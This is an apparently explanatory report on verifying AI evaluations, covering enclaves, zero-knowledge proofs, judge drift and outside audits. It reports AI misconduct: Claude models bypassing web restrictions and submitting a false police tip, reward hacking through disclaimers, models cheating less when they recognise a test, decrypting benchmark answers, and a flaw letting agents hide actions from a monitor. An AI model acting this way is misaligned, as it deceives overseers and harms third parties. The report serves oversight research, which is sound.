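Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors without graphics chips (GPUs). They compressed the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic replies.

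| Set-up | Tokens (word fragments) per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a processor that had no enclave. Most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same number of cores. The enclave cost twice as much as the ordinary processor mainly because it needed a larger machine.

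Even this overhead is manageable for a test. Generating 500 replies of 300 tokens each would take the prototype nearly 23 hours but cost only about $9. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with enclave support to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, though they did not measure this.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test, completed by August 2026, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran unused prompts from a safety benchmark on Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google and AVERI could both approve the code before the encrypted weights and prompts entered Google's enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the run.

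### What a zero-knowledge proof shows and hides

An enclave's attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, but a zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines such a proof as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The test data gets its own commitment. The owner then proves a statement such as "the model behind the first commitment scores 98% on the data behind the second, under the agreed scoring rules".

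The proof works because most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) represents each table as a polynomial and checks at random points that the polynomials satisfy the relation required by a correct multiplication. If the owner had changed even one number in the result, the relation would fail at almost every point. The verifier can therefore detect the change by checking a few random points, chosen after the owner has committed to the numbers, instead of repeating the whole computation.

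Whoever makes the proof needs both the model's weights and the test data, so a supplier that proves its own score must see the auditor's questions, which an enclave would have hidden. The auditor can prevent the supplier from training the tested model on these questions by revealing them only after the supplier has committed to the weights. The auditor then needs new questions for the next version.

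### A fair-lending proof on real mortgage data

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) designed proofs for US bank examiners, who check whether lending models treat groups of applicants differently. They used a simple statistical model that decides on a mortgage from four facts: the applicant's income, the loan amount, the ratio of the applicant's debts to income, and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. They aimed to prove the size of the gap between the model's approval rates for white and non-white applicants, using real applications from 2022.

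Putting all the records into one calculation failed because the running total exceeded the range the proof software could handle. With 8,192 records, the average error was about 98%. Uddin and colleagues therefore split 32,768 records into 32 batches and proved the approval counts for each. Anyone can add up the published counts and calculate the gap, but the weights and the individual applications stay private.

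Each proof took about four seconds to make, and checking all 32 took less than two seconds. The gap was 6.2 percentage points, close to the 6.5 points in the full set of 102,477 records. The model would fail under the 5-point limit that Uddin and colleagues use as an illustration. The counts also reveal the size of the gap, whereas Uddin and colleagues' estimate of how much information leaks assumes that only a pass-or-fail answer is revealed.

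### The largest language models with measured proofs

The fair-lending model has only a handful of parameters, while language models have billions. In April 2026, Bicakci described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as requiring too much computation to be practical. By November, the largest model with a measured proof was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system for models of about 32 billion parameters, attributes that proof to Anthropic's system FlashProve. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the results of tests that an auditor chooses, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Liao and colleagues cover models of up to 8 billion parameters that score other models' answers, much as the bank's judge does.

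The table gives times for the largest model each system proved. FlashProve's times come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way to check a model's answers.

| System | Parameters | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | about 21 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 121.8 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 to 56 seconds |
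| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens, plus time to commit to the weights | under half a second |
| VRMaaS | 8 billion | 206.1 seconds for 512 tokens | 4 to 5 seconds |

The systems prove different things, so these times can't be used to rank them. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including any random choices between words, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. With one proof per conversation, the bank would reach that number in six days, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

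Sable and FlashProve also convert the model to whole numbers before proving it. Their proofs need exact arithmetic, but AI chips normally round numbers in ways that depend on the hardware and on how they group requests. Solberg's conversion of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Unless the supplier also serves the converted version, the proof is about a slightly different model from the one customers use.

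### Choosing between hardware and proofs

Enclaves are much faster than proofs. The prototype's enclave slowed its processor by about 10%. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times. Proofs may still be affordable for a test. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 500 test conversations of that length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU.

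Proofs no longer lag behind enclaves in the size of model they can handle. The enclave prototype had to use a compressed model with 8 billion parameters, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that secure computing on Nvidia's H100 did not work across several GPUs. Google's test shows that an enclave can hold at least a small commercial model.

Enclaves and proofs also differ in what the user must trust. An enclave's user relies on the chip maker, its signing keys and hardware without flaws. Uddin and colleagues point to Foreshadow and Plundervolt, two attacks that broke the protection of Intel's SGX enclaves. A proof's user relies on mathematical assumptions and correctly implemented software.

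Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result more credible but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the model's weights or the test questions.

For a private test of a closed model, the bank's auditor should probably use an enclave, because it hides the questions from the supplier. A proof is the better choice when the parties can't agree on a chip maker to trust.

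### What commercial services offer

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) used product documentation from May 2026 to rate how ready such methods were at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari rated running a model in an enclave with attestation as "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years away. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, and some of Nvidia's AI chips support them, but none of the four companies offered attested replies through its ordinary model service.

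Ansari estimated that zero-knowledge proofs and certificates for each reply were five to ten years away. The estimate for proofs already looks too pessimistic, because it is based partly on the view that they have been demonstrated only for small models. Three of the companies had tools for evaluating models, but none signed the results cryptographically.

Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure because its OpenAI service largely duplicates OpenAI's own. But this omits a relevant Azure service, described by Bicakci, that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved.

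Other companies are also working on this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on protecting model weights and users' data, but not a product. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a startup called Attestable reported proofs at 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model in August 2026, but released nothing outsiders could use to reproduce the result. For now, the bank would have to choose a specialised service, negotiate attestation with its supplier or run an open model in a rented enclave.

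### When a valid proof supports a poor conclusion

According to Bicakci, attestation shows that the approved model and scoring rules processed an unaltered input, but not that the resulting decision was good. If the bank's test contains no customers who ask for advice a second time, an enclave will correctly attest a high score even though the test missed the assistant's main weakness. A proof of a judge's score can also be valid when the judge mistakes personal advice for general education. Liao and colleagues don't claim that the scoring models they prove are unbiased.

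The fair-lending study shows how much the data can affect a result. One application contained an impossible loan-to-value figure, probably a code for missing data. After Uddin and colleagues capped extreme values, the gap in the full set fell from 9.1 to 6.5 points. They attribute the drop to that one record, although the cap changed other values too. Either figure could have had a valid proof.

In the fair-lending design, a random number from the examiner decides which records enter the test, but a lender could still remove unfavourable records from the pool beforehand. Uddin and colleagues propose that the lender commit to the whole pool when it files its regular reports, before anyone knows the random number. They have not built this part.

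### Matching each reply to the tested model

A proven test score doesn't show that customers are using the tested model. *Attestable Audits* allows the owner to test a compressed version and deploy the full one. An attestation shows that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype's results, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on general knowledge and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, although other settings also differed. The bank should test the version it will deploy.

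In the fair-lending study, a proof made with one version of the model failed when the researchers checked it with the key for a retrained version. This stops a lender from passing off an old proof as one for the new version, but the examiner still can't tell which version the lender uses on real applications.

Attesting each reply would close this gap. In the last stage of the method from Schnabl and colleagues, a second enclave serves the model to users. It compares the model's hash with the one in the published test result and stops if they differ. Otherwise, it signs a statement with every reply, linking the model, the user's message, the reply and the test score. When the bank's customer asked about her £20,000, the bank would store the reply's statement in its compliance record. An auditor could later confirm that the model that advised her was the one that passed the test.

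The model's hash alone isn't enough, because the assistant's behaviour changed when the bank's engineers rewrote its instructions, even though its weights stayed the same. The statement must also cover the instructions and settings, as Song's design does, and identify the request. Liao and colleagues tried attaching a valid proof to the wrong request, model or settings, among other substitutions. An ordinary proof still passed in all six kinds of substitution, while a proof that included these details failed every time, as it should. The bank would also have to reject any reply without a valid statement, or the supplier could use a cheaper model and leave the statement out.

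Proving every reply still takes a lot of computation. Proving just the judge's scores for 100,000 conversations of 512 tokens, with the largest model Liao and colleagues tested, would keep about eight GPUs busy for a month. Song reduces the work by checking random pieces of the computation. If at least half the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song chose 105 checks because a dishonest supplier could keep generating new proofs until one passed. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the supplier's chance of success would be about 1 in 2⁴¹.

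With these settings, however, a supplier could skip just under half the computation and still pass every time. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, would affect nearly all of the computation. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would take about 6.6 times as many checks. So far, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters has taken 450 seconds of GPU time, so enclaves are the more realistic way to attest every reply.

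Attestation would also slow updates. Even a small change to the weights gives the model a new hash, so the bank would have to repeat the test before customers could use the new version.

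## Correcting the system and keeping the scores valid

The bank's compliance record links the violation that a reviewer confirmed on 11 November to a letter, a test run and new instructions for the assistant, but it doesn't prove that the new instructions removed the cause. Fewer flags from the judge in December wouldn't prove it either, because the number of flags can fall even if the assistant gives as much personal advice as before.

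### Containing the violation and finding its cause

Containment limits the harm before anyone knows why it happened. The letter helps only one customer. To protect the others, the bank could have the assistant hand over to an employee whenever a customer asks which fund to choose. The bank should also search for similar replies sent since version 41 of the instructions went live.

In July 2026 Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding runs in which this might have happened. The earliest incidents it had found by the end of July dated from April. The search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

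Blocking bad outputs protects people but can hide whether the cause is still there. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that safeguards that block a model's actions limit what the company can learn about how the model would act without them. If the bank installs a filter that stops fund recommendations, almost none will reach customers, even if the assistant writes as many as before. The bank should log and count the blocked replies too.

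To find the cause, an engineer can replay the customer's conversation and change one thing at a time. Replies vary from run to run, so each version needs perhaps twenty runs. If the assistant gives advice in twelve of twenty runs when the customer asks twice, and in none when the customer asks once, the instructions probably don't cover repeated requests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger test of the company's suspicion that flawed training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, had contributed to the July incidents. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is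 good evidence that cheating in training can cause such behaviour, but weaker evidence that it caused the July incidents, because every environment in the experiment was flawed, whereas Anthropic had flagged just over 10% of those in its normal training mix. Anthropic also blames the tests themselves, in which Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did.

### Choosing what to change

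| What the investigation finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't cover the situation | The assistant's instructions |
| The assistant ignores a clear instruction | The model |
| The judge misreads a kind of reply | The judge or its criterion |
| The judge ranks replies well but flags too many or too few | The threshold |
| Experienced reviewers disagree about what the rule means | The policy |

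New instructions or a new model can change what customers are told, but a new judge, threshold or policy changes only what the bank counts as a violation, unless someone acts on the new results. A manager under pressure to reduce violations could therefore lower the count without improving what customers are told. To guard against this, the bank can require labelled examples of the judge's errors before anyone changes the judge, and a written decision from the policy's owner before anyone changes the policy.

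It should also avoid changing the assistant and the judge in the same week. If it has to, it should use both the old and new judges to score a sample of conversations from before and after the change. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the new assistant or the new judge changed the flag rate.

Sometimes the best correction is to return to an earlier copy of the model and retrain from there. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments that had produced the habit, and resumed from an earlier copy.

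### Retesting and approving the change

The bank's engineer wrote version 42 of the instructions to fix forty known failures, so passing those conversations is weak evidence that it will work on others. A colleague should write new cases that include other products and customers who ask a third time. If the assistant gives no personal advice in 100 independent new cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the assistant's failure rate on such cases is below about 3%.

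The new version could also overcorrect and refuse to explain funds at all. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers this problem, and Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. The bank's regression tests should therefore include requests from customers who want only an explanation.

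Someone other than the engineer should then approve the release. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It returned flagged environments to use only after their owners fixed them and they passed a new review. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The bank could have a second person re-read a sample of dismissed flags.

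### What shows that a correction worked

Reviewers found the forty bad replies while reading about half of the flagged conversations. Since the judge catches about 80% of violations, there were probably about 100 such replies that month. Even if version 42 prevented all of them, the bank's violation rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points, from about 2.6% to 2.5%. The PPI++ estimate has a margin of ±0.5 points, so the bank can't tell from the overall rate whether the fix worked.

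The bank has to look at the kind of conversation where the problem occurred. Suppose customers ask for a recommendation a second time in 1,000 conversations a month, and the assistant used to give personal advice in 10% of them. Reviewers read 200 of these conversations from before the change and 200 from after it, without knowing which are which. If they find 20 violations in the older group and 4 in the newer one, the rate has fallen by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±5 points.

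The fall could still have another cause, such as easier questions in December. OpenAI avoids this problem by having different models continue the same stored conversations, with personal details removed. The bank could take 200 stored conversations up to the second request, let versions 41 and 42 each write the next reply, and mix the replies for reviewers. Any clear difference would come from the instructions, because the questions are the same.

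The replay shows what the fix does under controlled conditions, and the live sample shows whether the problem has gone away in use. The bank should close the case only when it has both results, and reopen it if reviewers find the same kind of reply again.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where the model submitted a false tip. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip claimed a sighting of someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

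According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection took 72 days and reporting another nine, so faster reporting alone would have saved little time.

The order in which Anthropic reviewed its tests may explain part of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the review began with cybersecurity evaluations and only later widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Starting with the most dangerous tests was reasonable, but it left more ordinary ones unexamined for longer.

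Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the cases it found into four categories. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

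The form submissions had several causes. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions in the police case banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it closed the copy by accident. A clearer ban might have prevented the police tip, but it would not have fixed a practice form that failed to load.

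A technical block can work in all three situations, so it makes sense to contain a problem before its causes are clear. Anthropic shut down the testing process behind the police tip and suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. An earlier suspension had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. By 13 November, Anthropic said it had temporarily stopped many internet evaluations and was using real-time monitoring for web-search tests that still needed a connection.

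As a longer-term correction, Anthropic is changing its training and fixing or removing environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. Its new monitoring blocked every reported case in a test on those cases. The result is encouraging, but the test has the same weakness as testing the bank's new instructions on the forty known failures, because future cases may look different.

Rijo points out that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore have no starting rate to measure the correction against. Anthropic is now searching a much larger pool of transcripts and plans to report new cases, so the number of reported cases could rise even if the behaviour becomes rarer.

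### Detecting drift with a running total

Drift is a change over time in the model, its use or the judge that makes earlier measurements unreliable. The bank's judge flags 4% of about 3,333 conversations a day, or about 133. Suppose its specificity falls from 98% to 97%, while the assistant and its customers stay the same. The judge still flags 80% of the violations, which make up 2.6% of conversations, but now also flags 3% of the compliant ones:

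0.80 × 2.6% + 0.03 × 97.4% ≈ 5%

That is about 166 flags a day. A busy day might produce that many by chance, so the bank needs a test that responds to a run of high days. The statistician E. S. Page proposed one in 1954, the cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of flags on day *t*, and *k* is a level between the normal count and the count the bank wants to detect. A day with more than *k* flags raises the sum, and a day with fewer lowers it, though never below zero. The test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, *h*. In this example *k* is 150, about halfway between 133 and 166, and *h* is 40. The judge's specificity falls on day 3.

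| Day | Flags | Flags minus 150 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | −22 | 0 |
| 2 | 144 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 161 | +11 | 11 |
| 4 | 170 | +20 | 31 |
| 5 | 158 | +8 | 39 |
| 6 | 172 | +22 | 61 (alarm) |

If conversations were independent, these settings would detect the fall after about three days on average and almost never give a false alarm. But hundreds of customers may respond to the same advertisement. If that tripled the variance of the daily count, the bank could expect a false alarm roughly every five months. It should therefore choose *h* by running the test on data from past months.

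If specificity fell by only half a point, the judge would flag about 150 conversations a day. With the chosen *k*, the sum would then have no steady upward trend, and an alarm would take about three weeks on average. A lower *k* would catch small changes sooner, but *h* would have to rise to prevent extra false alarms.

The bank needs a second sum to detect unusually low counts. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the judge would miss about 500 more violations a month, but flags would drop to about 116 a day, which could look like an improvement on a dashboard.

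A cumulative sum also helps detect slow decline. Dussert notes that existing systems keep a model in use while its score is above the threshold, even if the score is steadily falling. GovLLM's quarantine has this limitation. Dussert proposes considering whether a model's scores are rising or falling, but has not yet tested the idea.

### How a fixed reference set finds the cause of an alarm

The alarm shows that flags have increased but not why. If the bank used the judge's old error rates, it would estimate the violation rate at 3.8% and might rewrite instructions that were working.

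A fixed reference set can show whether the judge has changed. Suppose the bank keeps 500 compliant conversations and 50 violations, all labelled by people, and has the judge score them every week. The judge normally flags 10 of the compliant ones. After its supplier updates the underlying model, it flags the same 10 and five more. The texts and labels haven't changed, so the difference must come from the judge.

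Five extra flags might be random variation between runs, so the bank should repeat the test and also compare the raw scores. The fixed set is still much more informative here than a new sample. If the system raised 15 false alarms in 500 new compliant conversations, its true specificity could be anywhere from about 95% to 98%, and the bank couldn't be sure that anything had changed.

If the reference set gives its usual result, the bank needs newly labelled conversations to distinguish the remaining explanations.

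| Reason for the rise in flags | Fixed reference set | New human labels |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has changed | 15 false alarms instead of 10 | Violation rate still 2.6% |
| The assistant gives more personal advice | No change | Violation rate about 3.8% |
| Customers ask new questions that confuse the judge | No change | Violation rate still 2.6%, with more false alarms |

The set slowly goes out of date, because it contains past questions from customers and answers from old versions of the assistant. The bank can add a new batch every few months, but it should report the results for each batch separately. Otherwise, a change in the set could look like a change in the judge.

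### Training a model on the judge's scores

The bank could train the assistant by rewarding replies that get low scores from the judge. This would discourage personal advice, but it would also reward advice worded in ways the judge does not detect, just as the flight-booking experiment rewarded false alarms.

A reward for good behaviour can fail in the same way. Anthropic trained a model with a reward intended to encourage honesty, and the model kept exploiting it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The bank's assistant might learn to put "this is not personal advice" before a personal recommendation.

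Suppose training makes the advice subtler but no less common, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. The flag rate drops from 4% to 3%. Correcting it with the old error rates would give an estimated violation rate of about 1.2%, less than half the true rate.

The downward cumulative sum would raise an alarm, but the bank would probably take it as a sign that the training had worked. The fixed reference set would give its usual result because the judge hasn't changed. Only human labels on the new replies would reveal the problem.

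The same risk applies to monitoring during training. Anthropic modified the monitor it deployed in higher-risk training environments so that training would not reward a model for evading the monitor.

### Retraining a judge on its own labels

Human labels are expensive, so the bank might let the judge label thousands of conversations and train a new version on the results. About 49% of the judge's flags are false alarms, so nearly half of the "violation" labels would be wrong. About 99.5% of the labels on unflagged conversations would be correct, but the wrong ones would be on the subtle violations that the judge needs to learn to catch.

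Repeating the process can make the labels worse. Gan and colleagues cite R-Zero, a system in which a language model trains on problems and answers it generates itself. The accuracy of its labels fell from 79% to 63% over successive rounds.

Gan and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only labels for which their certificate limited the expected error rate. Across six rounds of collection, between 0% and 4.1% of the labels were wrong. The method allowed a judge with no human training labels from a new field to perform as well there as one trained in that field.

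The method could help the bank, but the judge's most confident labels come mostly from cases it already handles well. Training on labels above its 0.9 threshold could help a new version recognise blatant advice, but subtle advice such as "people in your position often choose this fund" would remain as hard to recognise as before. The bank would also have to check the certificate again after each round of retraining, because the scores would change.

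Any human verdicts in the training data should be ones that reviewers entered before seeing the score, so that they don't repeat the judge's mistakes.

### Loosening a threshold to clear the queue

A manager could eliminate the bank's review queue by raising the flag threshold from 0.7 to 0.85. In the earlier calibration sample, 30% of flags scored above 0.85, so the judge would flag only about 1,200 conversations a month.

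The published flag rate would fall from 4% to 1.2%, but the assistant would break the rule as often as before. The judge would miss about 950 violations that it used to flag, and its sensitivity would fall from 80% to about 43%.

The new threshold might still be a sensible use of reviewers' time, as long as the bank doesn't present the lower flag rate as a fall in violations. The compliance record contains every raw score, so the bank can publish the flag rate at both thresholds for several months. It also has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again. With the new figures, the corrected violation rate is still about 2.6%.

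### Models that recognise a test

A test score predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves similarly in both settings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's models on a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one sentence to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
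|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 recognised a test as clearly as this, the test would understate its cheating on the same task by a factor of nearly five. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The transcripts were also hard to interpret. At first peralice thought the automated grader was raising false alarms in other tests, but a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own code.

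Anthropic's measurements also suggest that awareness of tests is increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, a related model. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the safety scores.

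OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, even though these models often reasoned about what a test was looking for. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they misstated how often models respected warnings in real use.

To correct for this, the bank should run the same case with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did, and compare test results with labelled live conversations of the same kind. It can't assume that the real rate is always higher. Test questions copied from real customers will be harder to recognise than neat invented ones. But when OpenAI simulates tool responses for an agent, the agent can still recognise the test from inconsistencies in those responses, and newer models are better at noticing them.

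### Separate judges, hidden tests and fresh labels

If the bank trains the assistant on one judge's scores, it should use a different judge, the audit judge, to measure the result. If the training judge's flag rate falls from 4% to 2% while the audit judge's stays at 4%, the assistant has probably learned to avoid the training judge's flags without giving less advice. The audit judge's scores must not influence training, even indirectly through an engineer who keeps whichever version scores best.

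A second judge is only a partial safeguard because judges often share mistakes, as Kohli's panel did. If both of the bank's judges mistake subtle advice for education, their flag rates will fall together.

Keeping test cases hidden prevents the engineer from fitting the instructions to them. Secrecy matters more now that models can search for answers themselves. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a public test of web research and decrypted its answers.

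Hidden tests also become less reliable with reuse, because each time the engineer learns that a version has failed and tries again, the result reveals a little about the test. The bank could keep one hidden set for routine retests and another for use only before a major release. When reviewers find a new kind of failure, they can add cases based on it, as OpenAI does when its auditing agents find problems that its fixed tests miss.

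Fresh human labels are the strongest safeguard of the three because they don't depend on any judge. Each month, and after every change to the assistant or the judge, people should label a random sample of new conversations without seeing a score. The bank's random checks of unflagged conversations are the easiest reviews to cut when the queue grows, so the bank should set a minimum that the queue's manager can't reduce.

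## Outside auditors and regulators

The bank writes the policy, runs the judge, employs the reviewers and keeps the log. It also picks the calibration set and the method that turns flags into a violation rate. If its compliance staff believe that "people in your position often choose this fund" is only guidance, that belief will shape the criterion, the reviewers' training and the human labels, so every part of the loop will confirm it even if everyone involved is honest. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

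### What an auditor can do

An outside auditor can redo some of the bank's decisions. Suppose the auditor picks 200 of the month's 2,000 human verdicts at random, and its staff read those conversations without seeing the judge's score or the reviewer's answer. They disagree with the bank on 14, or 7%, which puts the disagreement rate for all 2,000 between about 4% and 11%.

The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Suppose that in 12 of the 14, the bank found no violation and the auditor found one. If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one audit in 77. Either the bank reads its policy too leniently or the auditor reads it too strictly. The bank's policy owner is a poor choice to settle that dispute, so the regulator should settle it where the policy restates a law.

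The auditor can also plant test cases. The bank already plants some in its review queue, but the auditor can insert them earlier, where conversations enter the judge, and tell only one or two of the bank's engineers. Suppose the bank reports a sensitivity of 80%, but the judge flags only 22 of the auditor's 40 planted violations. The 95% interval for its sensitivity on these cases is then about 40% to 69%. The bank may have overstated the judge's sensitivity, or the auditor may have written unusually hard cases, which is less likely if the cases are adapted from real conversations.

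Cases planted this early test the whole loop. With the way it currently divides review places, the bank corrects about 1,340 of roughly 2,560 violations a month. About 21 of the 40 planted violations should end in a correction even if every part works as designed. A bank that publishes only its judge's 80% figure leads customers to overestimate how well the system works.

An auditor who samples conversations from the bank's own log cannot pick any that are missing from it. The auditor should instead get the list of conversations directly from another party that records them, such as the model's supplier.

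Finally, the auditor can check whether findings led to corrections, which outsiders have not always been able to do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026 to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

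The exercise is still good evidence that outsiders find problems insiders miss. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, in which one staff member also found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

METR (2026) reviewed a written safety argument, the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating AI research, then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ, and METR promised another review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. The bank's auditor could follow up on corrections in the same way, by publishing a list of open findings and closing each one only after retesting it.

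### The White House accord

The US government now backs outside audits of the largest AI developers but does not legally require them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates for these controls and audits, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists those dates.

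| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Provide an independent check | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
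| Independent board committee | Review compliance with the accord | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

In the bank's loop, the judge and thresholds act as internal controls, and the staff who measure the judge's errors and correct the assistant act as the internal team. The auditor checks both the controls and the team, and the board committee should make sure that managers act on the auditor's findings.

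The accord is voluntary and, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, carries no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its text suggests that companies "should" adopt the four layers and that "it may make sense to codify" them later.

The December deadline is also easier to meet than it looks. As Stan points out, the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, so a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with them. The board committees should meet only a month later, probably before they have an audit to read.

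The auditor's job is still vague. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The auditor could test a model, which shows how that version behaved on those tests, or test the company's controls and internal team, which gives some reason to expect that the company will catch the next version's failures too. A company could keep its promise by having the auditor test only the model.

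### METR at Anthropic, and four assessors at OpenAI

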